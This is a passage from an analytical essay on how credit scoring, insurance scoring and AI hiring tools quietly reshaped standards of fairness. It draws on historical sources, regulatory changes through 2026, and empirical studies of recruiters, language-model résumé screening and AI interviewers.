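American lenders began using statistical scores in the late 1950s, so the history of credit scoring is long enough to show changes that a laboratory experiment would miss. Over that period, the law came to require equal treatment of borrowers, and lenders, regulators and insurers each influenced what that meant in practice.

### From character to points

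Nineteenth-century credit bureaus asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how department stores later employed credit managers who interviewed applicants and noted their dress and manner. These managers saw creditworthiness as largely a matter of good character.

In the 1930s some retailers and banks started awarding applicants points for characteristics such as occupation, income, neighbourhood and race, and gave credit to anyone whose total passed a threshold. As late as the early 1970s, one such system gave 7 points to white applicants, 4 to Hispanic applicants and none to black applicants. The designers chose some of the characteristics because they thought these showed moral fibre. In 1941 a doctoral student, David Durand, tested borrowers' traits against their repayment records and found, among other things,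 that women were better risks than men. Lenders largely ignored him. When Fair Isaac, the company behind today's FICO score, offered statistical scoring to 50 lenders in the late 1950s, only one replied.

A loan officer and a scoring system can reach different decisions on the same application. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), officers often used a series of hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject an applicant who failed one without looking at the rest. In a scoring system, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a nurse's debts are slightly over the limit, but she has repaid every loan on time for fifteen years. The officer might reject her because of her debts, while the scoring system might accept her. Scoring therefore changed the standard applied in practice to applicants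 like her, in this case to their benefit.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

In the 1960s and 1970s, civil rights and women's groups campaigned against lenders who turned away minorities or required a husband's permission to lend to a wife. The groups wanted lenders to judge applicants on their own merits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination based on sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin and other grounds.

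The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. They distinguish loan officers' judgment from scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which roughly means that the developers built them from real repayment records and showed they predict repayment. No system may use race or sex, but a statistically sound one may use age, provided age doesn't count against anyone 62 or over. BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, points out that the definition was meant to govern the use of age, not to define all credit scoring.

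Its influence went well beyond age. Kiviat writes that the government presented scoring as consistent and free of human prejudice, which encouraged lenders to adopt it as a defence against accusations of discrimination. Drawing on research by Martha Poon, Ochigame (2020) describes in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* how Fair Isaac appealed to statistical objectivity in the 1970s to fend off a proposed law that would have banned its scorecards, and to establish scoring as the proper way to show compliance. In 1979 the company's president told Congress that lenders used scoring in 20% to 30% of credit decisions. This resembles conversion, because a definition written to control the use of age came to support a general claim to fairness.

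Lenders could still use information correlated with race or sex, such as a postcode. Loan officers who avoided certain neighbourhoods had done the same, but Kiviat notes that complex statistical models made such proxies harder to identify.

The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group that had campaigned on credit, testified on the first draft of the regulations in 1975. In 1979 the Federal Reserve proposed further rules on how the Act applied to scoring, and NOW sent the Board its objections that summer. Late that year NOW disbanded its credit task force.

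### Classes of people and scored attributes

In 2022 the sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman offered an explanation of why people find it hard to organise against scoring. *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025), an exchange about their theory, sets out the argument and some objections to it.

Krippner and Hirschman contrast credit with car insurance. Insurers traditionally sorted drivers into classes, such as unmarried women aged 20 with driver training who drive for pleasure, and charged everyone in a class the same. A woman in that class knows roughly who the others are, and can say that people like her shouldn't pay more. A credit score instead adds up points for separate attributes, so people with the same score may have different attributes.

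Suppose a lender requires 200 points, and two women each score 190. One lost points because she had recently changed jobs, the other because she had moved house twice. If women change jobs more often than men, the lender will refuse more women for that reason, but neither woman can see this from her own result. Krippner and Hirschman conclude that scoring discourages political action because it weakens people's ties to recognisable groups.

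Rogers Brubaker largely agrees, but thinks a score doesn't classify people at all. It presents differences between them as differences in performance rather than identity, and the cut-off varies from one decision to the next. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, has six minimum scores, from 620 to 720, for loans that its lenders assess by hand. People just below one of these minimums have little reason to think of themselves as a group.

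Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy object that classes and attributes are two ways of presenting the same data. They use a table of car accidents that divides people into eight groups by sex, location and seat belt use. Among rural women without a seat belt, 973 were injured and 3,246 weren't, a ratio of 0.30. For urban men with a seat belt, the ratio was 0.035. A statistician can express the same pattern as a score:

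log(injured/uninjured) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × female + *b*₂ × rural + *b*₃ × no seat belt

Each attribute is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights *b* come from the data. Adding terms for combinations of attributes reproduces the table exactly. Fourcade and Healy therefore don't think scoring itself prevents people from organising. They put more blame on the constant collection of data about behaviour, and they expect that even odd categories can become political causes. After Hurricane Sandy, for example, homeowners whom federal maps had placed in flood zones campaigned together as "Stop FEMA Now".

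The mathematics supports Fourcade and Healy, but the number of groups matters in practice. Three yes-or-no characteristics make 8 groups. The Federal Reserve Board reports that a typical scoring model uses eight to fifteen characteristics, and fifteen yes-or-no characteristics would make 32,768 groups. Even if a lender published the whole table of groups, few borrowers would know anyone else in theirs.

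Campaigners could get round this by comparing how often lenders refuse women and men, or black and white applicants. But the rules against discrimination generally stop lenders from recording applicants' race or sex, except for mortgages. The rules were meant to keep prejudice out of lending, but they also removed much of the evidence a group would need for a complaint.

Visible classes don't guarantee that a complaint succeeds, either. Krippner, in *Gendered Market Devices*, studies legal challenges that feminists brought against life and car insurers in the 1980s and 1990s, most of which failed. California banned the use of gender in car insurance prices in 2019, joining only a handful of states. Lenders have been banned from using sex since the 1970s, although campaigners have had less to organise around in credit since then.

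### Insurers and actuarial fairness

Insurers also promoted a general view of fairness. According to Ochigame, citing the historian Caley Horan, civil rights and feminist activists argued in the 1970s that sorting customers by risk was discriminatory. The industry responded with advertisements promoting actuarial fairness, the idea that each person should pay for her own predicted risk. By the early 1980s, it had defeated efforts to pass a federal law requiring equal insurance prices for women and men.

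Suppose each driver in one group has a 10% chance of a $5,000 claim, and each driver in a second group of the same size has a 4% chance. If everyone pays the same, the premium is $350, leaving aside the insurer's costs. Under actuarial fairness, drivers in the first group pay $500 and those in the second pay $200. A driver in the first group can object that the 10% is wrong, but if it is accurate, she has no other grounds under actuarial fairness for calling her premium unfair, whether or not she could have reduced her risk.

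People haven't always accepted that accurate predictions make unequal treatment fair. In 1881 life insurers began charging black customers more, citing higher death rates among black Americans. Julius Chappelle, a black legislator in Massachusetts, proposed a ban in 1884. His opponents cited the mortality statistics, and he and his allies replied that the figures described the past and that black Americans could achieve equality in the future. The bill passed, and five other states adopted similar laws.

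Nobody with authority over the norm decided that fairness meant paying for one's own risk, but an advertising campaign promoted the idea publicly. Similar reasoning later appeared in official documents. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board said one benefit of pricing loans by risk was that safer borrowers no longer subsidised riskier ones as much.

Ochigame's history doesn't measure whether the public came to agree. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* reports a nationally representative survey on how fair Americans think it is for lenders and car insurers to use different kinds of personal data, including credit scores and web browsing history. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when they were told that the data predicted defaults or claims. If the industry hoped to persuade people that any accurate prediction is fair to use, it hadn't succeeded.

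### From approving loans to setting prices

Lenders first used credit scores to help decide whether to make a loan. In the late 1980s credit bureaus began selling general-purpose scores based only on their own records, which left out the income and occupation that applicants had usually given. Fair Isaac attributes about 35% of the FICO score's predictive accuracy to payment history and 30% to current debts. An applicant with a good salary but few past loans could now look worse to a lender than she would have on her application form.

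The question also changed from whether to lend to how much to charge. Kiviat describes how, in the late 1980s and 1990s, lenders increasingly accepted risky borrowers at higher interest rates, first for credit cards and car loans and then for mortgages. In 1995 Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, wrote to them that it would use FICO scores to help classify loans. A score of 660 became the line between prime and subprime loans. Freddie Mac's decision surprised even Fair Isaac, the company that developed the scores.

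From the mid-1990s, lenders increasingly predicted profit as well as repayment. A customer who repays everything at once is very safe but pays no interest. A scoring textbook that Kiviat quotes describes the ideal customer as someone with a high continuing balance who "misses the odd payment but does not default". In the terms used for the hiring model, lenders had changed the target variable. They could still talk about good customers, but different people now best fitted the description.

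Other businesses adopted credit scores. Car insurers use them to predict claims, landlords to predict missed rent, and hospitals to decide which debts to pursue. Employers have bought credit bureau files for more than a century, and the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lists employment and insurance among the permitted uses. Someone who falls behind on a loan may therefore pay more for car insurance, need a larger deposit to rent a flat, and face more suspicion when she applies for a job. Each company may have a reason to consult her record, but none has to consider the combined effect.

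### Policymakers who resisted insurance scores

Politicians noticed the spread of credit scoring because of its use in car insurance. Kiviat studied their resistance in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) to learn when people challenge the idea that data are fair to use if they predict well.

According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, policymakers objected to credit scores when the results clashed with their existing ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the scores were mysterious. Some tried to write exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances" into insurance rules, so that a driver wouldn't pay more because her score had fallen after the death of a spouse or child.

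A widow who missed credit card payments after the funeral may belong to a group that files more claims, which would justify a higher premium under actuarial fairness. The policymakers thought the reason for her low score also mattered. But their exceptions left prediction in place for everyone else, so they would have limited actuarial fairness without replacing it.

The resistance shows that people can notice a new standard and fight it even when the mathematics is obscure, but its success was limited. According to Kiviat's history of credit scoring, companies avoided major regulation by arguing that scores help them predict things they are entitled to predict, such as whether a driver will file a claim. Drivers may also have been unusually well placed to object, because the connection between a missed card payment and a car accident is not obvious. A missed payment seems much more relevant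 to a loan, so a similar shift in lending may be easier to overlook.

### What borrowers gained

Scoring made credit quicker and cheaper to provide. In the early 1970s, Bank of America took about a week to decide on a credit card application. The share of American households with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998, although Kiviat notes that other changes, including interest rate deregulation, also contributed.

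The Federal Reserve Board concluded in 2007 that credit scoring had raised the share of applications that lenders approved. It also thought that scoring's greater consistency might leave less room for personal prejudice. To compare groups, its staff matched the credit records of 301,536 people with information on race, sex and age from the Social Security Administration. They ranked the scores from 1 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint. The average rank was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 54.8 for Asian people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people. People under 30 averaged 34.3, compared with 68.1 for those aged 62 or over. People in low-income areas also had lower scores.

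Higher scores went with fewer serious payment problems in every group, so these gaps don't show that the scores were inaccurate. Black borrowers had somewhat more payment problems than their scores predicted, so the scores weren't underrating them on average. Recent immigrants did better than predicted, which suggests that a short American credit history made some reliable people look risky. When the staff took account of age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood, including an estimate of income, the score gap between black and white people fell by more than half, and the gap between Hispanic and white people fell by about three quarters. So scores can predict accurately and still pass on existing inequalities in income and wealth.

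The staff also found no clear evidence that scoring had helped most the groups that had previously borrowed least. Between 1983 and 2004 the share of families with some debt rose in nearly all groups, but the differences between groups mostly stayed about the same or widened. Among people with similar scores, black and Hispanic applicants seemed to be turned down more often, and black borrowers paid higher interest. Prejudice could explain some of this, but so could differences in wealth or employment that the data didn't include.

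Newer scoring models use more kinds of data, partly to score people whom older models can't. Kiviat cites a 2016 estimate that about 26 million Americans had no file at the main bureaus and another 19 million had files too thin or too old to score. Rent, phone and utility payments could help a young person or an immigrant who pays bills on time but has never had a loan. If their first score is low, though, it may mainly attract expensive lenders. Some models also use occupation or college subject. This brings back information about social position, which the bureau scores had left out, and could count against applicants from poorer families.

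### An open change in 2026

American regulators have recently changed the standard for fair lending much more visibly. For decades Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, which occurs when a lender applies the same practice to everyone but it disproportionately harms a protected group without a sufficient business justification. According to the Federal Reserve Board, a statistically sound scoring model would usually have such a justification. It could still be challenged if another model would serve the lender as well with less harm, or if one of its variables predicted repayment mainly by standing in for race.

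In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the regulation, removed this "effects test". Its page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact. The CFPB had proposed the change in November 2025. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

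In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). California's legislature, by contrast, passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). In October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court. Their case is set out in a press release from one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

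This change also altered the meaning of the Act's ban on discrimination without Congress rewording it. But an agency announced the change and gave its reasons, so opponents knew what had changed and when, and the agency can be sued over it.

The open change may still make silent ones harder to find. A lender that no longer has to answer for unequal effects has less reason to look for them. In May the CFPB also removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. If a new model started refusing far more businesses owned by women, outsiders would have less data to examine.

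### How silent the earlier shift was

Authorised bodies approved part of lenders' move from personal judgment to statistical scoring, which did not happen in secret. Legislators heard testimony about scoring while it was spreading. Congress banned the use of race and sex, and the Federal Reserve openly accepted statistically sound systems.

However, scoring later grew well beyond what had been approved. Regulation B described systems for judging whether applicants were creditworthy, and nobody revisited the meaning of "creditworthy" when lenders began to predict profit. Congress had permitted insurers and employers to use credit files in 1970, seventeen years before the first widely available bureau scores. That permission let insurers use borrowing records to set car insurance prices without a new decision by Congress, although state policymakers then contested the practice.

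Bankers wrote textbooks about profit scoring, but most borrowers couldn't see their own scores until California required companies to disclose them and Congress followed in 2003. The move from predicting repayment to predicting profit is therefore the best candidate in this history for a norm that changed without most people noticing. Software made the change cheap, but lenders made it deliberately because they wanted the profits.

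Public acceptance is harder to judge. Kiviat describes borrowers who think their scores are lower than they deserve, but who try to raise them rather than challenge the system. In one field experiment she cites, people who learned their scores began to behave more as lenders wanted. But they may have thought the system was unfair. A driver, for example, may object to her insurer's use of her credit score and still pay off her card early to improve it.

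## Hiring tools and the meaning of merit

Merit at work depends partly on someone's opinion of what good work is, so an employer can't tell whether it hired well as clearly as a lender can tell whether a borrower repaid. A hiring tool therefore relies on a proxy for merit, and the employer's staff may come to treat the proxy as merit itself.

### Forty top performers

Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, observed this happening in the human resources (HR) department of a large multinational in Europe, which they call MultiCo. Between October 2018 and April 2019 they spent 726 hours there, followed 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 50 formal and informal interviews. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places on the company's graduate trainee programmes.

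Before the software arrived, the HR team saw personal bias as the main threat to fair selection. The team took résumés away from the managers who assessed candidates and challenged managers who rejected someone for poor "culture fit" without explaining why. Managers joked about the "bias police" but generally agreed with the aim. One admitted shutting out a candidate because of how the man walked and spoke, and invited his colleagues to challenge him.

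The supplier, which the study calls NeuroYou, promised to eliminate bias. Its product used computer games to measure candidates' traits, such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. In a pilot, more than 350 trainee candidates and 40 employees with top appraisal scores played the games. An algorithm extracted the traits of the 40 employees and gave each new applicant a match score. A score of 95 meant that the applicant's traits were a 95% match with the top-performer profile. The HR team rejected applicants who fell below a threshold, and the rest went on to a video interview, a day of role plays and a panel of senior managers.

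At the first stage, then, merit had come to mean resemblance to 40 colleagues. Human opinion still played a part, but the people who wrote the appraisals used to choose the 40 had never met the applicants.

The pilot also showed that assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased, and they repeated the example at every panel. Senior managers were impressed, and some wanted to play the games themselves.

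The finding shows that the assessors and the appraisals favoured different people, but not which of them was right. Forty people is a small group, and a quiet employee with ten years' experience may owe her appraisal to things that a quiet graduate doesn't have yet. The HR team could call the assessors' preference a bias only because it had already accepted the 40 as the measure of merit.

### Managers and candidates object

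Recruiters soon stopped applying the fixed threshold consistently. The management programme in Germany attracted so many applicants that recruiters there could insist on a match of at least 85%, but those hiring for the supply programme in Britain had to accept lower matches. Recruiters also made exceptions for people just below the threshold. So the same score could lead to rejection in one country and an interview in another, depending on how many people had applied.

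A sales manager was furious when the software rejected his intern, who had scored 30%. The manager had watched him do the job well. The intern took the result to mean that he couldn't concentrate, and thought it was "kind of true". The HR team answered the manager by defending consistency, which didn't satisfy him.

Other managers feared that the company would end up "cloning people". Some began to compensate by quietly applying a second standard of merit, looking for qualities that the games didn't measure, such as whether a candidate let others speak.

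Some candidates also complained that they didn't recognise themselves in their results, and others that a game had given them no chance to show what they could do. A few found ways to get around the assessment. One rejected applicant opened a second account with another email address and scored well, but the HR team then rejected him for cheating.

By spring 2019, the algorithm's match scores clearly conflicted with the assessors' decisions. Assessors had turned down candidates with match scores of 92%. A candidate in Spain had missed the algorithmic screening, which would have rejected him, and received an offer. When the HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked, the manager of the analytics team asked whether the human assessment did. Neither could answer, because MultiCo had no measure of merit independent of both assessments.

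### Whose fairness prevailed

The 2019 paper ends with the dispute unresolved. In the fuller article, *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025), the HR department's version of fairness prevails and displaces the experts' practices. The article explains this by the way HR and the software increasingly supported each other. HR was already responsible for guarding fairness, which gave the software legitimacy, and the software's procedures supported HR's claim to that role.

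Consistency may also have had the practical advantage of being easy to check. An HR officer can confirm that every applicant played the same games and faced the same threshold without knowing anything about selling soap, but she would have to understand the work to judge whether the sales manager was right about his intern.

The change in what counted as fair at MultiCo comes closest to a silent norm change. The HR team had bought the tool to suppress bias, but it ended up defending the tool's consistency against people who had better evidence about a particular candidate. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at the company proposed this as a policy. Much of the rest was a deliberate choice that the company was entitled to make, since a company may set its own hiring standard. The HR team chose the 40 employees, approved the threshold and told managers and candidates about the software.

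The study can't show how many people gained or lost a place. The analytics team wanted to compare candidates before and after the algorithm, but some recruiters had started using it late and one had used the wrong version for a week, which spoiled the data. MultiCo was also unusual in having a hundred applicants for every post and an HR team already preoccupied with bias. A small firm that struggles to fill vacancies would probably have let the sales manager hire his intern.

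Some evidence comes from outside MultiCo. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research in which 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about hiring with AI and often turned questions of fairness into legal and reputational risks to manage. The research covers what people said, which may differ from what they do when they choose a tool. But someone who thinks of unfairness as a legal risk will naturally want a test that lawyers recognise.

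### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, American federal agencies adopted common guidelines on employee selection that include a test called the four-fifths rule. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts a racial, ethnic or sex group at a disadvantage.

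Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the invented city, and 200 of the women have career breaks.

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| All women | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |
| Women without a career break | 800 | 376 | 47% |
| Women with a career break | 200 | 44 | 22% |

The ratio for women is 42/50, or 0.84, so the city passes. It would fail with 390 women on the shortlist, because the ratio would then be 0.78. Women with career breaks do less than half as well as other women, but the rule doesn't detect this because a career break isn't one of its categories.

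The agencies meant the rule as a rough guide to which employers deserved a closer look. An employer who fails can still defend a test by showing that it relates to the job, and passing doesn't guarantee that a procedure is lawful. The ratio is convenient for suppliers because calculating it takes only a list of decisions and each candidate's sex or race. Developers can calculate it for a draft model, remove the inputs that widen the gap, and repeat this until every group's ratio reaches 0.8. The supplier can then tell clients that the model is free of adverse impact. *AI bias in hiring*, a page by the assessment company Assessio, presents correcting adverse impact as the company's defence against biased algorithms.

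In this way, engineers came to treat a question meant for investigators as a specification, much as a definition written to control the use of age in lending came to support a general claim that credit scores were fair. Clients can seldom check such claims. According to *Invisible Filters* (2025), Raghavan and colleagues found that many hiring systems marketed as fair relied on proprietary scoring and opaque inputs, which made them hard for employers or outside auditors to assess.

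As a definition of fairness, the four-fifths rule leaves out most of what an applicant might care about. A tool can pass without measuring merit at all, as a lottery normally would. A supplier who tests only its own stage can also miss a disparity that grows over the whole process. If women pass both the shortlist and the interview at 0.84 times the men's rate, each stage meets the rule's threshold of 0.8, but the overall ratio is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71.

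*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes a real audit that found a similar problem with averages. Galdón-Clavell examined a seven-stage public employment system, with about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. The groups fared about equally overall, but the overall average hid disparities by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one group.

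The four-fifths rule has still done some good. A supplier whose model must reach a ratio of 0.8 has a reason to look for one that predicts as well with a smaller gap between groups' selection rates, whereas interviewers who trust their instincts may never calculate the ratio. Some hiring-audit laws now require employers to publish it.

### Résumés written by the model that reads them

Language models brought a preference for their own writing, which no demographic test measures. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. They had several language models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its text. A model then compared the human-written summary with its own and picked the stronger.

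The larger models nearly always preferred their own summaries to human ones. After adjusting for length, tone and other signs of quality, Xu and colleagues put the gap at 67 to 82 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Three of the models preferred their own summaries even when human raters had judged the human summary better. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

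In a simulation of 24 occupations, a model chose four of ten summaries for interviews. People had written five and the model had written the other five. The model was 23% to 60% more likely to choose its own summaries than those written by people. The disadvantage for human writing was greatest in fields like sales and accounting.

This changes the standard, because the model treats applications written with the employer's own chatbot differently from the way human readers would, and an applicant's choice of chatbot has nothing to do with their qualifications. The size of the change in real hiring is much less certain. The models were given only the summaries, whereas a screening tool would normally read the whole résumé, and there were just 18 human raters. The models are also about two years old, but the preference was stronger in the larger ones, so newer models won't necessarily be free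 of it.

Small design choices made a large difference. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut its gap from 82 points to 61. Combining its vote with those of two much smaller models cut the gap to 30. An employer unaware of the problem will get whichever version the supplier built.

### What a good cover letter used to show

Chatbots also affect what human readers can learn from an application. A carefully tailored cover letter is useful evidence only if able applicants are more likely to write one. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and 80% of them send a good letter, compared with 20% of the others. An employer who receives a good letter can then be 80% confident that its writer is able. If everyone has a chatbot and those shares rise to 95% and 90%, the employer can be only 51% confident, barely above the 50% of all applicants who are able.

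An employer who still awards ten points for a good letter hasn't changed any rule, but the points no longer reward what they used to, much as the $200 firearms tax stopped deterring buyers. This is policy drift, caused by the applicants' software rather than the employer's. It hurts able people most, particularly those without a well-known university or employer on their résumé, who had few other ways to stand out.

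Employers seem to respond to polished writing. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which help from an algorithm improved applicants' writing and increased their chances of being hired. By itself, this shows only that outcomes changed. Recruiters may have valued clear writing as much as before, while more applicants could produce it. Clearer writing may also have helped some applicants show skills they really had. But if recruiters learn to distrust good letters and turn to tests or past job titles instead, their hiring standard will have changed without any of them intending it.

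### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Many companies leave the final decision to a person, as MultiCo did, so that someone can correct the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works when the software is biased. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations with help from a simulated AI designed to prefer candidates of certain races.

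Participants showed little bias when they had no AI recommendations, according to a University of Washington summary. When they received recommendations, they mirrored the AI's preferences. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that participants picked the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time.

The participants' new standard was biased because the researchers had built the bias into the tool. The experiment therefore shows how a tool's standard can spread to its users, but not how often real tools have biased standards. The participants also had no stake in the result. A manager who will have to work with the person she hires may examine a recommendation more carefully, as the sales manager at MultiCo did.

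Some of the same researchers also tested actual language models for bias. Three models that ranked résumés preferred names associated with white people 85% of the time and names associated with women 11% of the time. They never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) likewise reports significant discrimination by some systems in a simulation, especially against Black men. These results show that the standard is biased, but they can't show that it has changed, because human recruiters may have the same preferences.

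Amazon abandoned a hiring model that, according to *Invisible Filters*, marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club" because it had learned from data in which most of the people hired were men. If the model faithfully copied the old preference for men, its standard was biased but not new.

### When an AI holds the interview

The largest experiment so far varied only who interviewed applicants and left the hiring decisions to people. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company in the Philippines that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

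Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, an increase of 12%. Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The share of applicants who started work and stayed at least a month was also 17% higher with the AI. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

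Recruiters may have made the extra offers by applying their old standard to better evidence, since the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more of the information recruiters look for. If recruiters had become more lenient, one would expect the new employees to leave sooner or work less well.

But a smaller result in the same study suggests that the standard changed. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how much each score counted towards an offer. An interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10.0-percentage-point higher chance of an offer when recruiters held the interview themselves, and 7.1 points when the AI held it. For the language test, the figure rose from 11.5 points with recruiter interviews to 13.7 with AI interviews.

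An applicant who is average in the interview and a standard deviation above average in the language test is more likely to get an offer than one with the reverse scores. The difference is 1.5 percentage points with a human interviewer and 6.6 with the AI. Changing who asked the questions made the ability to talk well about yourself count for less, though nobody at the company seems to have decided that it should.

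The estimate of the language test's extra weight is fairly uncertain, and the recruiters may have been sensible to rely less on a conversation they hadn't taken part in. Still, this is a measured case of a working standard changing while the criteria stayed the same. The recruiters also trusted the AI's interviews less than their own, which complicates the idea that people simply defer to machines. But they were reviewing a conversation, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had a recommendation to follow.

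### Human hiring as the alternative

A changed standard is a loss only if the old one was better, and human hiring was already unfair to some applicants. *Invisible Filters* cites a study of online recruitment platforms by Hangartner and colleagues (2021), which found that immigrants and members of ethnic minorities received fewer callbacks. In the Philippine experiment, 5.98% of surveyed applicants who had spoken to a person reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those who had spoken to the AI.

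Purdue University's *Algorithmic bias in hiring* argues that there is very little evidence of a widespread problem with hiring software. It cites a review of the 40 most-cited articles, which found that most of their writers were speculating with little knowledge of the technology. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 212 publications and argues that AI has a heightened potential to conceal inequality, partly because people tend to regard it as legitimate before anyone has examined it. Both reviews could be right, since well-hidden inequality would leave little evidence.

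Direct comparisons of people and software are more useful than studies of either alone, but Bogers (2026) notes in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that they remain scarce. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran the best one so far, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each score the same 1,019 recorded interviews.

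The recruiters and the AI would have produced very different shortlists. Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and only 42% of the AI's. Members of underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, made up 32% of those interviewed, 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Because the interviews were identical, the difference comes from the standards applied, not from who applied for the job. An employer who switched from the recruiters to the AI would hire different people without changing the job advertisement, and many of those who gained would come from groups that the industry has tended to overlook.

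The AI's standard may also be closer to merit. Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When they used both scores together to predict this outcome, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

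The recruiters' scores had familiar weaknesses. A recruiter's mark for the first answer largely predicted the marks for the other four, with correlations above 0.8, while the AI's marks for different answers were much less alike. Recruiters' scores also drifted and became less predictive over the working day.

However, finding a job is an imperfect measure of merit. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found one. Most of America's hundred largest companies use the same tool, so some applicants may have found work because the tool also gave them a high score at another employer. The score would then partly be predicting its own effects, as a shared credit score can. And if employers undervalue some workers, a tool that predicts employment well will undervalue them too, like the model that ranked John above Daryl because so many people at the widget factory were racist.

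Automation also changed who stayed in the applicant pool. Some applicants had to record their answers with no interviewer present. This cut the share who completed the next step by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview, while a live online interview cut it by 17 points. Many well-qualified people dropped out, and women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete a recording. *Better Together* (2025), which reports two other field experiments, found that only about a quarter of applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. A tool can favour women when it scores interviews and still lead some women to drop out, and a comparison of scores would show only the first effect.

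People have mixed views on whether such hiring is fair. In a survey by Avery and colleagues, people with suitable skills rated a recorded interview 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and a live one 7.8. Across the four online studies in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, participants acting as applicants judged algorithm-driven hiring less fair than hiring by people, with or without an algorithm's help. But when Jabarian and Henkel let real applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Those applicants had somewhat lower test scores on average, so some of them may have expected a person to judge them more harshly.

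## Recommender systems and beliefs about what others accept

The software that ranks a social media feed determines which posts each user sees first. This might affect informal norms, such as how rudely people may treat their opponents and which subjects deserve public attention. Unlike the standards that lenders and employers apply, such as creditworthiness or merit, these norms are not named in a law or policy, so there is no official wording to compare with practice. The change to look for is in people's beliefs about what others accept, which may shift without their noticing and perhaps later alter what they accept themselves.

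### From predicted engagement to a perceived norm

Engagement is the general term for the reactions that platforms predict when they rank posts. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In simplified form, a post's score for a given user is

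*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the estimated probability of one kind of reaction and each *w* is the weight the company gives it. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A calm post that 5% of readers would like and 0.5% would answer scores 0.10. An insulting post that 2% would like and 2% would answer scores 0.22, so it ranks higher, even if most of the answers are furious.

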